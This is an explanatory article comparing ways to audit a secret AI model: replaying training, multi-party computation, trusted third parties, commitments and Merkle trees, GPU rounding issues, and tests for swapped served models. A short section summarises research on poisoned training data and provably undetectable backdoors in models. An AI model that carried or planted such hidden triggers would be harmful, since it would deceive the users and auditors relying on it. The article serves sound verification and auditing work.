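# Auditing a proprietary AI model without disclosure: replayed training, multi-party computation and trusted third parties compared

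## The problem: checking a secret model when neither side trusts the other

Auditing a proprietary AI model means checking a claim about a model that its provider, the company that trained it, keeps secret. The auditor may be a user, a rightsholder, a regulator or a hired firm. A provider may claim that it trained on no copyrighted pictures, or that its recommender system does not suppress anyone's posts. The evidence is in files that the provider will not publish, and the auditor has no particular reason to trust the provider's description of them.

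Suppose a provider has trained an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, on 1,020 photographs of flowers. A photographer suspects that some of them are hers, or are cropped, resized or recoloured copies of hers. The provider denies it. She cannot check this without some form of access to the training photographs, which the provider does not want to give her.

The figures come from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), which reports a copyright audit on a research collection of that size, with 102 classes of flower. (The collection is public, so the secrecy in the photographer's case is hypothetical.) The audit looks for similar pictures as well as identical files. A network extracts numbers, called features, from each picture, and similar pictures have similar features. The audit checks that no training picture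 has features close to those of the rightsholder's work. An agreed computation of this kind on the provider's data and weights is called the audit function. Ideally, the audit reveals only the function's result, which here is a yes or a no.

### What the provider holds

An image classifier is a long arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, often millions, called weights. The formula's layout is called its architecture. Many models share the same architecture, so one provider's model differs from another's mostly in its weights.

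Training is the process that finds them. The provider feeds in a batch of training data, in this case photographs with the correct flower name attached, and runs the formula forward to get a guess for each. It measures how far the guesses miss. Then it works backward through the formula to find, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight grew a little. This rate of change is the gradient. The provider moves each weight a small way in the direction that lowers the error:

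w′ = w − η · g

Here w is the old weight, g its gradient, w′ the new weight and η the learning rate, a small number such as 0.01. At that rate, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 becomes 0.48. Updating all the weights once in this way is called a gradient step. With batches of 30, one pass through the 1,020 photographs takes 34 steps, and fifty passes take 1,700.

Training can involve random choices in at least two places. The provider either draws the model's starting weights at random or copies them from a public model, and normally shuffles the photographs. A computer generates random choices from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence, so the same seed gives the same starting weights and the same shuffle. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point to known attacks in which a dishonest trainer chooses the data order to make the model behave differently on certain inputs, and nobody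 can detect the change afterwards.

Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so the trace of any one photograph spreads across the entire model. The finished weights contain no list of the training pictures, so the photographer could not read her answer off even a full copy of the weights. A full copy of the pictures would not be enough either, because a folder of 1,020 innocent photographs proves nothing until someone shows that this particular model was trained on it. Anyone who has the data, the seed and the training settings can in principle rebuild the weights, so releasing all three is nearly the same as releasing the model.

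### Why providers keep it secret

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for it. Many language model providers therefore keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests over a network. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that Twitter published its recommendation algorithm but not the weights. Training data is expensive to gather, and competitors would like to know what a provider chose to include. The provider may also have no right to release some data, such as medical images.

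Courts have not settled how far trade-secret law protects training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it in December 2025. The complaint calls datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that a federal court refused to block the law in the meantime, finding the trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI appealed, and *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical at the hearing on 18 November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile published their summaries, as Julius Hattingh notes in a commentary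 for the Institute for Law & AI, so not every provider regards this much disclosure as ruinous.

The photographer gains little from any of it. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. A summary might tell her which collection the provider drew on and in which years, but that would only give her a lead.

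The TRAIN Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further by letting a copyright owner who swears to a good-faith belief that a developer used her work obtain a subpoena for copies of that work, or for records sufficient to identify it. If the developer failed to comply, a court could presume that it had used the work, according to National Law Review's *TRAIN Act Targets Transparency in Generative AI Training Practices* (2026). This would be a real penalty for not responding, but it would do much less about a developer that replies promptly with incomplete records, because the copyright owner would have no way of knowing that they were incomplete.

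### A false answer and a leak

The auditor fears a false answer, and a provider could give one in several ways. It could run the check correctly, but on a folder from which it had removed the photographer's pictures. It could train a second model that would pass the check and present that one. It could also wait to see what the auditor tests for and then adjust the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for auditing language models, guards against this last method by having the auditor choose the test material once the provider can no longer change the model in response.

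The provider fears that an auditor with access to its files might copy them, sell them or store them insecurely. The audit's answers can also leak information. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues observe that "output the training data" is a computable audit function, and that a provider may decline such an audit. A rightsholder who may ask about one picture learns only whether it was in the training set, but a competitor who may ask about a hundred thousand can compile a partial inventory of the set. Hiding the computation does not prevent this, because the leak is in the answers, so the two sides have to agree on which questions the auditor may ask and how often.

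Auditors can have secrets as well. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) treat both the auditor's test questions and the provider's model as needing protection.

Letting the auditor see more makes it harder for the provider to lie but puts more of the provider's secrets at risk, and restricting what the auditor sees has the opposite effect.

### Semi-honest and malicious parties

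Since the 1980s, cryptographers have studied computation between parties who distrust each other, and they classify those parties by how badly they might behave. A semi-honest party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* also calls such a party "honest-but-curious". A malicious party may depart from the procedure in any way to learn secrets or corrupt the result.

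The semi-honest assumption is sensible in some cases. The textbook's example is when everyone trusts the participants to act honestly, but the participants cannot promise that nobody will ever break into their storage. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, says the assumption suits only parties who "essentially trust each other" but have some other concern, such as accidental leakage.

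An audit cannot assume a semi-honest provider, because that would assume most of what the audit is meant to establish. A semi-honest provider would, by definition, feed in the pictures it trained on and run the check as agreed. If the photographer could assume that, she could ask the provider whether it used her pictures and believe the answer. The provider also has a motive to cheat, since admitting that it used them may lead to a licence fee or a lawsuit. An auditor therefore has to plan for a malicious provider, even if most providers are not malicious.

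This may be too gloomy about well-known companies, which have reputations to lose. Aumann and Lindell make roughly this argument for business and politics in general. They define a covert party as one that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, which seems a fair description of how firms behave in many commercial dealings. Their procedures catch each attempt to cheat with a fixed probability, one half in the basic version and nine tenths in a somewhat less efficient one.

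Even protection against fully malicious parties leaves a gap that matters for audits. Aumann and Lindell define security by comparing a real procedure with an ideal one, in which an incorruptible outsider collects everyone's inputs and does the computation. Even in the ideal procedure, a cheating party may send the outsider a false input. A procedure can therefore meet the definition of security against malicious parties and still return a correct answer about the wrong data. Closing the gap requires a commitment, which is a short published value that fixes the data and weights in advance without revealing them, and some evidence that the committed data produced the committed weights.

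### A thesis from 2024

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe three existing ways to carry out such an audit and find problems with each. In the first, replay, the provider releases the data, the random seed and the final weights, keeping none of them secret, and the auditor repeats the training to check that it produces the same model. The second is multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result from their inputs without revealing them to one another. This keeps the data hidden but, they write, requires every party to act honestly, and the versions that withstand malicious parties need enormous bandwidth, up to five petabytes by their rough estimate to train one small image network. The third is a trusted third party, an outsider whom both sides allow to see the secrets and whose report both accept. They consider this rarely practical because the outsider must see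 trade secrets, needs scarce expertise and strong security, and in many cases does not exist.

The comparison is one paragraph in the introduction to a paper that proposes a competing protocol, ZkAudit. The protocol uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation on secret inputs was done correctly and reveal only its result. That is a reason to treat the comparison as a thesis and check the basis for each part, though not a reason to dismiss it.

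The objection to replay is inherent in the method. It could weaken only if someone found a way to replay just part of the training run, or to replay it where the data could not leak.

The objection to MPC concerns efficiency. Well before the paper on trustless audits, Aumann and Lindell reported that, under suitable cryptographic assumptions, parties can securely compute any function no matter how many of them are malicious, though seldom efficiently. So the claim that MPC needs honest participants holds for its efficient versions, and the rest of the objection depends on the bandwidth figure, which is for training a network under MPC. Comparing 1,020 photographs with another one involves no training and should need far less bandwidth, but the comparison alone would not show that the model was trained on those 1,020 photographs.

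The case against third parties has the least support. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite no survey or failed negotiation, and their own cost comparison suggests the opposite. They compare the cost of one of their audits with that of a financial audit of an S&P 500 company, which averages $13 million, and large companies show their confidential books to outside financial auditors every year. Whether model providers would accept something similar is an open question, more about institutions than mathematics.

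### Five tests for any method

Both sides' fears and the ways a provider can cheat suggest five criteria for judging replay, MPC, third parties or any alternative.

1. A lying provider is caught. The method must expose a provider that swaps the data, alters the weights or falsifies the computation, either with near certainty or with a probability high enough to deter. This is harder than it sounds. Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *AudiFair*, a scheme for checking the fairness of secret models, fault some earlier schemes for missing attacks by which a dishonest provider can pass. An honest provider must also be able to clear itself, or no provider will volunteer.

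2. A curious auditor learns only the result. The yardstick is again the ideal outsider, who would hand the photographer a yes or a no and nothing more. A method passes if everything else she sees during the audit is something she could have made up herself from that answer.

3. The result concerns the model in use. A clean bill for a model that sits in a drawer is worthless to the photographer if customers are using another one. Schnabl and colleagues make this an explicit aim: users should be able to verify that they are dealing with the model that passed. Masserova and colleagues note that other schemes need continuous auditing with real users while the model is in service, which is a heavy burden.

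4. Outsiders can rely on it. The photographer may have to convince a court, and other photographers may want the same assurance without repeating the work. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues want a proof that any party can check after the fact. An auditor who inspected the files under a confidentiality agreement may be fully convinced and still have only her word to offer.

5. The cost is bearable. Cost includes computing time, data traffic, expert labour and the security needed to guard whatever secrets change hands, and what counts as bearable depends on who pays and what is at stake. A sum that a listed company spends on its accounts without much thought is out of reach for one photographer, for whom an audit that costs more than the licence fee in dispute is hardly worth starting. Size matters as well. Liang and colleagues still describe proving a complete training run as prohibitively expensive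 for models built on the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, so a method that copes with 1,020 flowers may be no use for a model trained on much of the internet.

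## First step: stating the claim and fixing the data and weights

"No copyrighted work was used" is too vague to check, and taken literally it is nearly always false. Copyright arises when someone creates a work, so almost any recent photograph is copyrighted, including those a provider has paid for. California's AB 2013 asks developers whether their datasets contain copyrighted material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such answers are too vague to be useful to creators. It suggests that a membership query would help more, because a creator could submit a work and learn whether it is in the training set. According to the paper, no current policy requires this.

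Even a membership query leaves open what counts as the same work, since a photograph saved at a lower quality is already a different file. The audit function has to settle this in terms that a computer can evaluate. For the photographer, the claim becomes: no training image has features closer than a threshold t to those of any image on this list. Write D for the training images, R for her list and φ(x) for the features of an image x:

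F(D, R) = pass, if ‖φ(x) − φ(r)‖ ≥ t for every x in D and every r in R; otherwise fail

The double bars stand for distance. Suppose the network extracts only two features (real networks extract hundreds or more) and gives her picture of a tulip the values (0.8, 0.3). A training image at (0.7, 0.4) is 0.14 away, and another at (0.1, 0.9) is 0.92 away. If t is 0.2, the nearer image counts as a copy and the provider fails. With 1,020 training images and 50 pictures on her list, the function makes 51,000 such comparisons.

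If t is too low, the audit misses a heavily cropped copy, and if it is too high, the audit flags a stranger's picture of the same flower bed. The two sides could set t by testing the function on pairs of pictures they already know to be copies or not. They also have to agree on the feature network and on whether the audit reveals a single verdict or the number of matches. A fail shows that the training set contained a similar picture, but this does not prove infringement, because the provider may hold a licence.

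### What the claim is about

The photographer's function reads only the training data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write out functions for several other claims. One about the training procedure passes if

h = Train(S)

where h is the finished model and S is the training data together with the random choices made in training. This function needs everything the provider has.

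Checking a claim about the finished model requires the weights and some test data, but no training data. For accuracy, the function calculates the share of test items that the model gets wrong and compares it with a limit. For fairness, it may compare how often the model gives each of two groups a favourable answer. If a loan model approves 60 of 100 women and 70 of 100 men, the gap is 0.10, which passes if the limit is 0.15.

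The photographer could also frame her complaint as a claim about the finished model. Liang and colleagues propose a scheme for language models that can prove how large a model's error is on one chosen text. An unusually small error is a common sign that the text was in the training data. An audit that used a similar test on her pictures would not need the training data. The evidence would be weaker, though, because a model may also have a small error on a picture it wasn't trained on, and Liang and colleagues do not claim to prove how a model was trained.

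Claims about a model's behaviour in service are harder to define precisely. To check whether a recommender system buries a post, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate the post's rank by comparing its score with those of randomly sampled items. They need 600 samples to estimate the rank to within 5 percentage points and 14,979 to estimate it to within one. The result describes real users' experience only if the inputs are real and the model is the one those users are using.

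### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Once the function is settled, the provider has to fix the data and weights on which it will run, which it can do by publishing their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one pixel of an image gives an unrelated one. For the hash functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If a provider publishes the hash of its weights in March and produces a matching file in June, the auditor can be confident that it is the March file.

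Luck and colleagues require a commitment to be binding, so that the provider cannot feasibly open it to two different contents, and hiding, so that nobody can learn the contents from it. A bare hash is binding but does not hide enough, because anyone can hash a public photograph and look for the result among the published hashes (a dictionary attack). The photographer might welcome being able to find exact copies of her work without asking anyone, but a competitor could run the same search, and neither would find a resized copy.

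The remedy is a salt, a secret random number that the provider joins to the file before hashing:

c = H(m ‖ ρ)

Here m is the file, ρ is the salt, H is the hash function, and ‖ means "followed by". To open the commitment, the provider reveals m and ρ, and anyone can recompute c.

A provider with 1,020 photographs could publish 1,020 commitments. A Merkle tree reduces them to one by hashing them together in pairs. With four photographs it looks like this:

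- L1 = H(photo 1 ‖ salt 1), and likewise L2, L3 and L4
- N12 = H(L1 ‖ L2) and N34 = H(L3 ‖ L4)
- root = H(N12 ‖ N34)

The provider publishes only the root. To show that photo 3 is in the tree, it gives the auditor photo 3, salt 3, L4 and N12. She computes L3 from the photo and salt, then N34 from L3 and L4, then the root from N12 and N34, and checks that the result matches the published root. She learns nothing about the other three photos. In a tree of 1,020 photos, the provider would need to give her ten hashes instead of two, and in a tree of a million, about twenty.

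Each leaf can also cover the item's source, its licence and how the trainer processed it, as in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). A provider then cannot change a picture's recorded origin after a complaint arrives, although the original entry was only the provider's unverified claim.

The commitment can also help fix the seed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) computes the seed by hashing together the hashes of all the training items and a number the provider picks. Altering one item changes the seed and therefore the whole data order, so a provider cannot fix the order first and then craft data to suit it. The provider can still try several seeds by changing its number, which the scheme allows because developers often run the same experiment more than once.

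A path through a Merkle tree proves that a picture is in the dataset. The photographer wants to know that neither her pictures nor near-copies of them are in it, which requires running the audit function over every leaf.

### Committing first and choosing the test afterwards

If the photographer sends her 50 pictures before the provider has committed to anything, the provider can delete any matches from its folder and commit to what is left. A provider that has to commit on the day it releases the model does not yet know who will complain or about which pictures.

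Similarly, a provider that knows which feature network the audit will use might retouch its copies until their features fall just outside the threshold. The two sides could instead agree on a shortlist of public networks, with a threshold for each, and let the auditor pick one after the commitment. The provider would then have to get its copies past every threshold on the list, which is harder, though perhaps not impossible.

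The order matters just as much for tests of a finished model. Luck and colleagues found that a provider who knows the test data in advance can pass an audit with a model that does badly on new data, and they judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable. Their own template has three steps:

1. The provider commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws test items at random and sends them over.
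3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on those items.

Because the model is fixed before the draw, its error on the test items is probably close to its error in general, and the auditor can calculate how close. If the aim is an error of at most t, she accepts a measured error of up to t + δ, where δ is a margin for chance. With n test items, the probability of wrongly passing a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ is at most

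2e^(−2nδ²)

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02 this is about 0.0007. So if t is 5%, the auditor passes any model that gets up to 7% of the items wrong, and a model with a true error above 9% has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. Halving δ while keeping the same probability takes 40,000 items, four times as many. The calculation assumes the auditor can draw items resembling those the model will be given in use, which may be the hardest part in practice.

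A test loses this protection once the provider has seen it, so the auditor needs new items for the next model. The photographer is worse off than someone testing accuracy, because one audit shows the provider which pictures she cares about and she cannot replace her portfolio.

Checks on the training record follow the same order. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for verifying training runs, the provider finishes training and posts its Merkle commitments to a blockchain, where it cannot alter them. A random draw selects the stretches of training to check only after the commitments are posted.

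### Was the model trained on the committed data?

Say that 12 of the 1,020 photographs are hers. The provider trains on all 1,020, then replaces her 12 with harmless photographs of tulips and commits to the altered folder. The hashes are correct, every Merkle path leads to the root, and the audit function returns a pass. After committing, the provider cannot change the folder, but nothing links the folder to the weights. Replay or a zero-knowledge proof of training could establish that link.

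A smaller version of the problem arises before training, when providers resize and clean pictures. If the commitment covers only the processed files, an error or a trick at that stage would go unnoticed. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a complete audit must also establish that the input data are valid and were processed correctly. They suggest adding separate proofs for database queries and for general-purpose programs.

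### Is the list complete?

A provider can commit to 1,008 innocent photographs, train on all of them, and add the photographer's 12 without listing them. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that the disclosed data were used (precision) and checking that nothing else was (recall). They write that recall is very difficult to verify unless the auditor knows which items to test for. The photographer has her 12 pictures and can look for signs that the model was trained on them, but a regulator who wants to know whether anything at all is missing from the list doesn't know what to look for.

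The method of Choi and colleagues has the same limit. It reruns only part of the training, and they acknowledge that it can miss small additions of undeclared data, so it "cannot yet detect copyright violations". This seriously restricts its use here, because most individual rightsholders own only a tiny share of any large training set.

In principle, checking every gradient step would close the gap. If the auditor can account for all 1,700 steps between the starting weights and the finished ones, the provider could not have used an undeclared picture in any of them. But the protocol that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose lets a provider start from a public model that someone else trained. If that earlier training included the photographer's pictures, they would not be on the provider's list, and the audit would still pass. The claim should therefore either cover only the images used since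 the starting model or require training from random weights.

### Do customers get the committed model?

To catch a provider that serves customers a different model, the auditor can send the service pictures and compare its answers with the committed model's. If the two models disagree on 5% of pictures, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 100 random pictures is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the provider sends only a tenth of its requests to the other model, disagreements fall to 0.5% of requests, and the auditor needs about 600 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

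This assumes that the committed model always gives the same answer to the same picture. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare patterns across many answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one such test, which compares one answer from the service with many from a trusted copy of the claimed model and checks whether the service's answer ranks among them as chance would predict.

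Honest services complicate the comparison because they run the same model with different settings, which are usually undocumented. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test designed to tolerate these differences. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one case, never detecting an older release of the same model served from the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings, even with 400 requests. In the trials that compared the two tests, the rank-based test, adapted to allow for the same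 range of honest settings, detected no 10% substitutions.

Both tests require the auditor to run the claimed model herself. This is easy with the openly published models in these experiments, but she cannot run a secret model. Someone who holds its weights would have to run the comparison, and she would have to trust the result. Alternatively, the provider could attach to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that it came from the committed model, as Luck and colleagues describe.

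### Poisoned data and hidden behaviour

A provider can also train on poisoned data, meaning examples that someone has chosen or altered to plant a hidden reaction in the model, and declare all of it. No method of auditing prevents this. Replay would still reproduce the weights, a proof of training would still be valid, and the account of the training would be accurate. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list poisoning among the things their protocol does not prevent.

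Looking inside the model may not help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can give certain simple kinds of model a hidden trigger, or backdoor, that no efficient test can detect even with the full weights and training data. This is tolerable for the photographer, since she is asking what was in the folder, but it is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants assurance about how a model will behave.

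*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor's trigger rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The defender does this essentially by repeating the attacker's training. The proof assumes that the defender already has those examples, and finding them may be harder than reconstructing the rule. It also doesn't cover backdoors that a trainer writes directly into the weights or plants through the random choices of training. That last possibility is a good reason not to let the provider choose the seed freely.

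## Replaying the whole training run from released data and seeds

Replay is the most direct way to tie a set of weights to a set of data. The full procedure has five steps:

1. The provider hands over the training data, the starting weights, the seed, the training code and settings, and the final weights.
2. The auditor checks the data and the final weights against the provider's commitments.
3. She runs the code with the same seed, so that it draws the same photographs in the same order, and takes every gradient step from the first to the last.
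4. She hashes the weights she ends up with and compares the result with the hash of the provider's final weights.
5. If the two hashes match, she runs the audit function on the data.

In the flower case, this means 1,700 gradient steps. If the provider trained on the photographer's 12 pictures and then swapped them for tulips in the folder, the tulips produce different gradients, which change every later step, and the hashes don't match. The hashes also don't match if the provider trained on the 12 pictures but left them out of the folder. The fifth step is easy because the auditor has the folder and can compare its contents directly with the photographer's 50 pictures.

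### What each item gives away

| What the provider releases | What the auditor learns from it | Why the check fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every picture, and how the provider selected and labelled them | She cannot compute a single gradient |
| Seed and data order | Little by themselves, but they complete the recipe | The same pictures in another order produce another model |
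| Starting weights | Which earlier model, if any, the provider built on | She would start from a different place and end in a different place |
| Code and settings | The architecture, the learning rate and the provider's training methods | Any mismatch could come from a setting she guessed wrongly |
| Final weights | The product itself | Without them or their hash, she has nothing to compare her result with |

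The auditor needs the seed because it determines the order of the data, which strongly affects the final weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained pairs of models that differed only in data order. The weights in each pair ended up about 120 times as far apart as those of models that differed only in the type of GPU, the processor used for training. An auditor who had to guess the order would get a mismatch even from an honest provider, which would then have no way to prove its honesty.

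The check would still work if the provider published only the hash of the final weights, but a successful replay rebuilds the weights anyway.

An auditor who starts partway through a run also needs the state of the training process at that point. Many training programs adjust each weight using its current gradient and running averages of its past ones, and change the learning rate on a schedule. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) therefore requires each saved checkpoint to include those averages, the position in the schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. Without them, a replay can depart from the original run even if the saved weights are correct. A replay from the beginning rebuilds all of this as it runs.

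*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) sorts models by how much outsiders can see. Customers of an online service see only its answers. An open-weight model also exposes its weights and architecture, and open training also exposes the training data, procedure and settings. Full replay is possible only with open training or when the provider privately gives an auditor the same access.

### Why an honest replay can give different weights

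The procedure assumes that the same program and data always produce the same numbers. On different hardware they often don't, because computers round.

Suppose a computer adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, correctly rounding each result to three significant digits. Working from left to right, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, then adds the second 0.004 and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

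Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. An example from Srivastava and colleagues adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic, then rounds the total to 16 bits. The result is 23.390625 if the numbers are added in that order, but 23.375 if 0.2 is added before 13.162813186645508. The two 32-bit totals differ by only about 0.000002, but one lies exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers and the other lies just above, so they round in opposite directions.

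Training a model consists largely of long sums. A GPU divides each sum among thousands of parallel threads, then combines their partial results. GPU types differ in their number of computing units and amount of fast memory, so they divide the same sum differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) attributes a further difference to tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices, because each tensor core design adds and rounds in its own way.

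*OPEN-1B*, a report from the company Gensyn on a model built for replay, lists other causes (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). Some hardware computes a × b + c as one operation and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's do not by default.

Even a shared seed can fail. Srivastava and colleagues asked several NVIDIA GPUs for random numbers from the same seed and got identical lists up to a length of 40,960. At 40,961 an older GPU began to differ from the others, and at 69,633 another did. (They got round this by generating long lists in pieces of 40,960 or fewer.)

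One different bit anywhere in the weights changes the hash completely, so comparing hashes would reject an honest provider. The differences can also grow. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. With the manufacturers' standard 4-bit arithmetic, the two runs' errors differed from the first step onward. Over 200 steps on educational web text, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was over 13%.

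For a small model, the auditor can avoid most of this by using the same type of GPU and switching on the software's deterministic settings. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU. For a large model, she would also have to copy how the provider divided the work among its GPUs, since spreading a model over four GPUs instead of two also changes the order of the sums.

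The auditor could instead accept weights that are close to the originals but not identical. *OVIG* takes this approach with gradients, on the grounds that exact replay is hard in training systems tuned for speed, and *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each kind of operation. But a tolerance wide enough to allow for differences between honest runs may also allow cheating, and Srivastava and colleagues cite work that exploited this to forge the records of an earlier scheme.

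### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues make the replay exact even when the provider and the auditor use different GPUs. Adding the same numbers in a different order first changes the last digits of the sum, so both train in 64-bit arithmetic and round the results to 32 bits after each layer of the network. This removes the unreliable digits in nearly every case.

Rounding fails when a result falls close to the halfway point between two 32-bit numbers. To use whole numbers as an example, suppose the provider's GPU computes 2.4999 and the auditor's computes 2.5001. The provider rounds to 2, the auditor rounds to 3, and the two runs diverge from then on. Rounding alone did not prevent this divergence in experiments.

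The provider therefore keeps a log of whether it rounded each result up or down. In the example, the provider logged "down", so the auditor rounds her 2.5001 down to 2, which matches the provider's value.

Copying every rounding decision would cause new errors. If the provider computes 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, while the auditor computes 3.0001, an instruction to round up would make her round to 4. The provider therefore logs a direction only when its result is further than a set threshold from the number it rounds to. Otherwise it logs "ignore", and the auditor rounds normally. With a threshold of 0.25 in the whole-number example, 2.4999 gets a direction because it is 0.4999 from 2, but 2.9999 doesn't because it is only 0.0001 from 3. The method works only if the GPUs' results never differ by more than twice the threshold. The paper supports that limit with tests of standard operations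 but doesn't prove it for every GPU.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on two models:

- ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, which they trained from random weights on a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures
- GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on Shakespeare

The experiments used three types of NVIDIA GPU, and in every pairing the auditor's weights matched the provider's exactly. Compared with a run without rounding or logging, training took the provider 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the replay took the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The paper lists the slowness of higher-precision arithmetic as a separate limitation, so the slowdown relative to ordinary training may be greater than these ratios suggest.

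The main burden is storing the log. Each entry has three possible values, so five fit in one byte. After compression, the log still took 96 MB per gradient step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. Training ResNet-50 for one hundred passes through 50,000 pictures in batches of 64 takes about 78,000 steps. At 96 MB each, the log would fill about 7.5 terabytes, and ResNet-50 is far smaller than current language models. Almost all of the log goes unused. In an average step, the auditor changed only 20 to 25 results because of it, though the ResNet-50 log has hundreds of millions of entries per step. Rounding more coarsely, to 27 bits, removed the need for corrections in these tests and did not noticeably harm the models, but it slowed training.

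A dishonest provider could also manipulate the log. If it knows which GPU the auditor will use, it could work out which of its logged rounding choices the auditor will have to follow, try different combinations and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the provider little power, because every candidate must still come from the declared data and settings, and the candidates differ far less than models trained on data in different orders. They leave open what a determined provider could achieve this way.

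### Finding the first disputed step

A mismatch at the end of a replay shows that something went wrong but not who is at fault, because the auditor may have made a mistake or be lying. A court could settle the matter by running the training a third time, but few courts would want to.

Srivastava and colleagues adapt a procedure that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for blockchains. The provider and the auditor each hash the weights at regular intervals during training and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. They first compare roots. If the roots match, every hash in the two trees matches and the dispute is over. If not, they compare the hashes one level down on the left, which cover the first half of the run. If those differ, the first disagreement is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. They repeat this within the disputed half, halving the stretch in question with each comparison.

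With one hash for each of the photographer's 1,700 steps, eleven comparisons are enough to find the first step where the two sides disagree. Suppose the weights agree after step 611 and differ after step 612. A judge then takes the agreed weights, runs only step 612 with the declared batch of 30 photographs, and checks which side's hash matches the result. A provider that refuses to reveal one of its hashes within a set time fails the audit. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the trees take up very little space.

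The search works only if honest replays match exactly. If two honest parties' weights differed in the last digit after step 1, the search would stop there every time and wrongly identify one of them as dishonest.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to larger models and weaker referees. A client gives the same training job to two or more firms, and a referee settles any disagreement. Hashing an 8-billion-parameter model together with its running averages takes about 15 seconds, which is too slow to repeat after every step. The firms therefore save a limited number of checkpoints, find the first interval on which they disagree, rerun only that interval with finer checkpoints, and repeat until they reach a single step. Each firm reruns less than 6% of the training with 20 checkpoints at each level and about 1% with 100, but the larger number increases the stored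 checkpoints from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

A single training step of a large model may still be too much for the referee to recompute, so Verde searches within the step for the first operation, such as one matrix multiplication, on which the firms had the same inputs but got different outputs. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

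### One honest auditor

Srivastava and colleagues assume that at least one of n auditors is honest. If nine auditors take bribes and the tenth replays the training properly, the tenth finds the mismatch, and the search gives her evidence that the judge can check. A dishonest auditor cannot frame an honest provider, because the judge's rerun of the disputed step would support the provider. If all the auditors are dishonest or careless, a false model passes. Verde has the same weakness, because its referee accepts one of the firms' results even when every firm cheats.

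Assuming that at least one auditor is honest, which is enough to expose a false claim, is mild compared with assuming that most are, and it suggests engaging several. But this assumption covers only the correctness of the result. Each auditor receives the data, the settings and the means to rebuild the weights, and can keep a copy even while following the procedure perfectly. Because a single dishonest auditor can leak the model, each one the provider adds increases the risk of a leak while reducing the risk that a false claim passes.

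The paper lists as a limitation that all parties must trust the auditor. If a provider fine-tunes models whose weights it keeps secret, the scheme works only with auditors it is willing to show those weights to.

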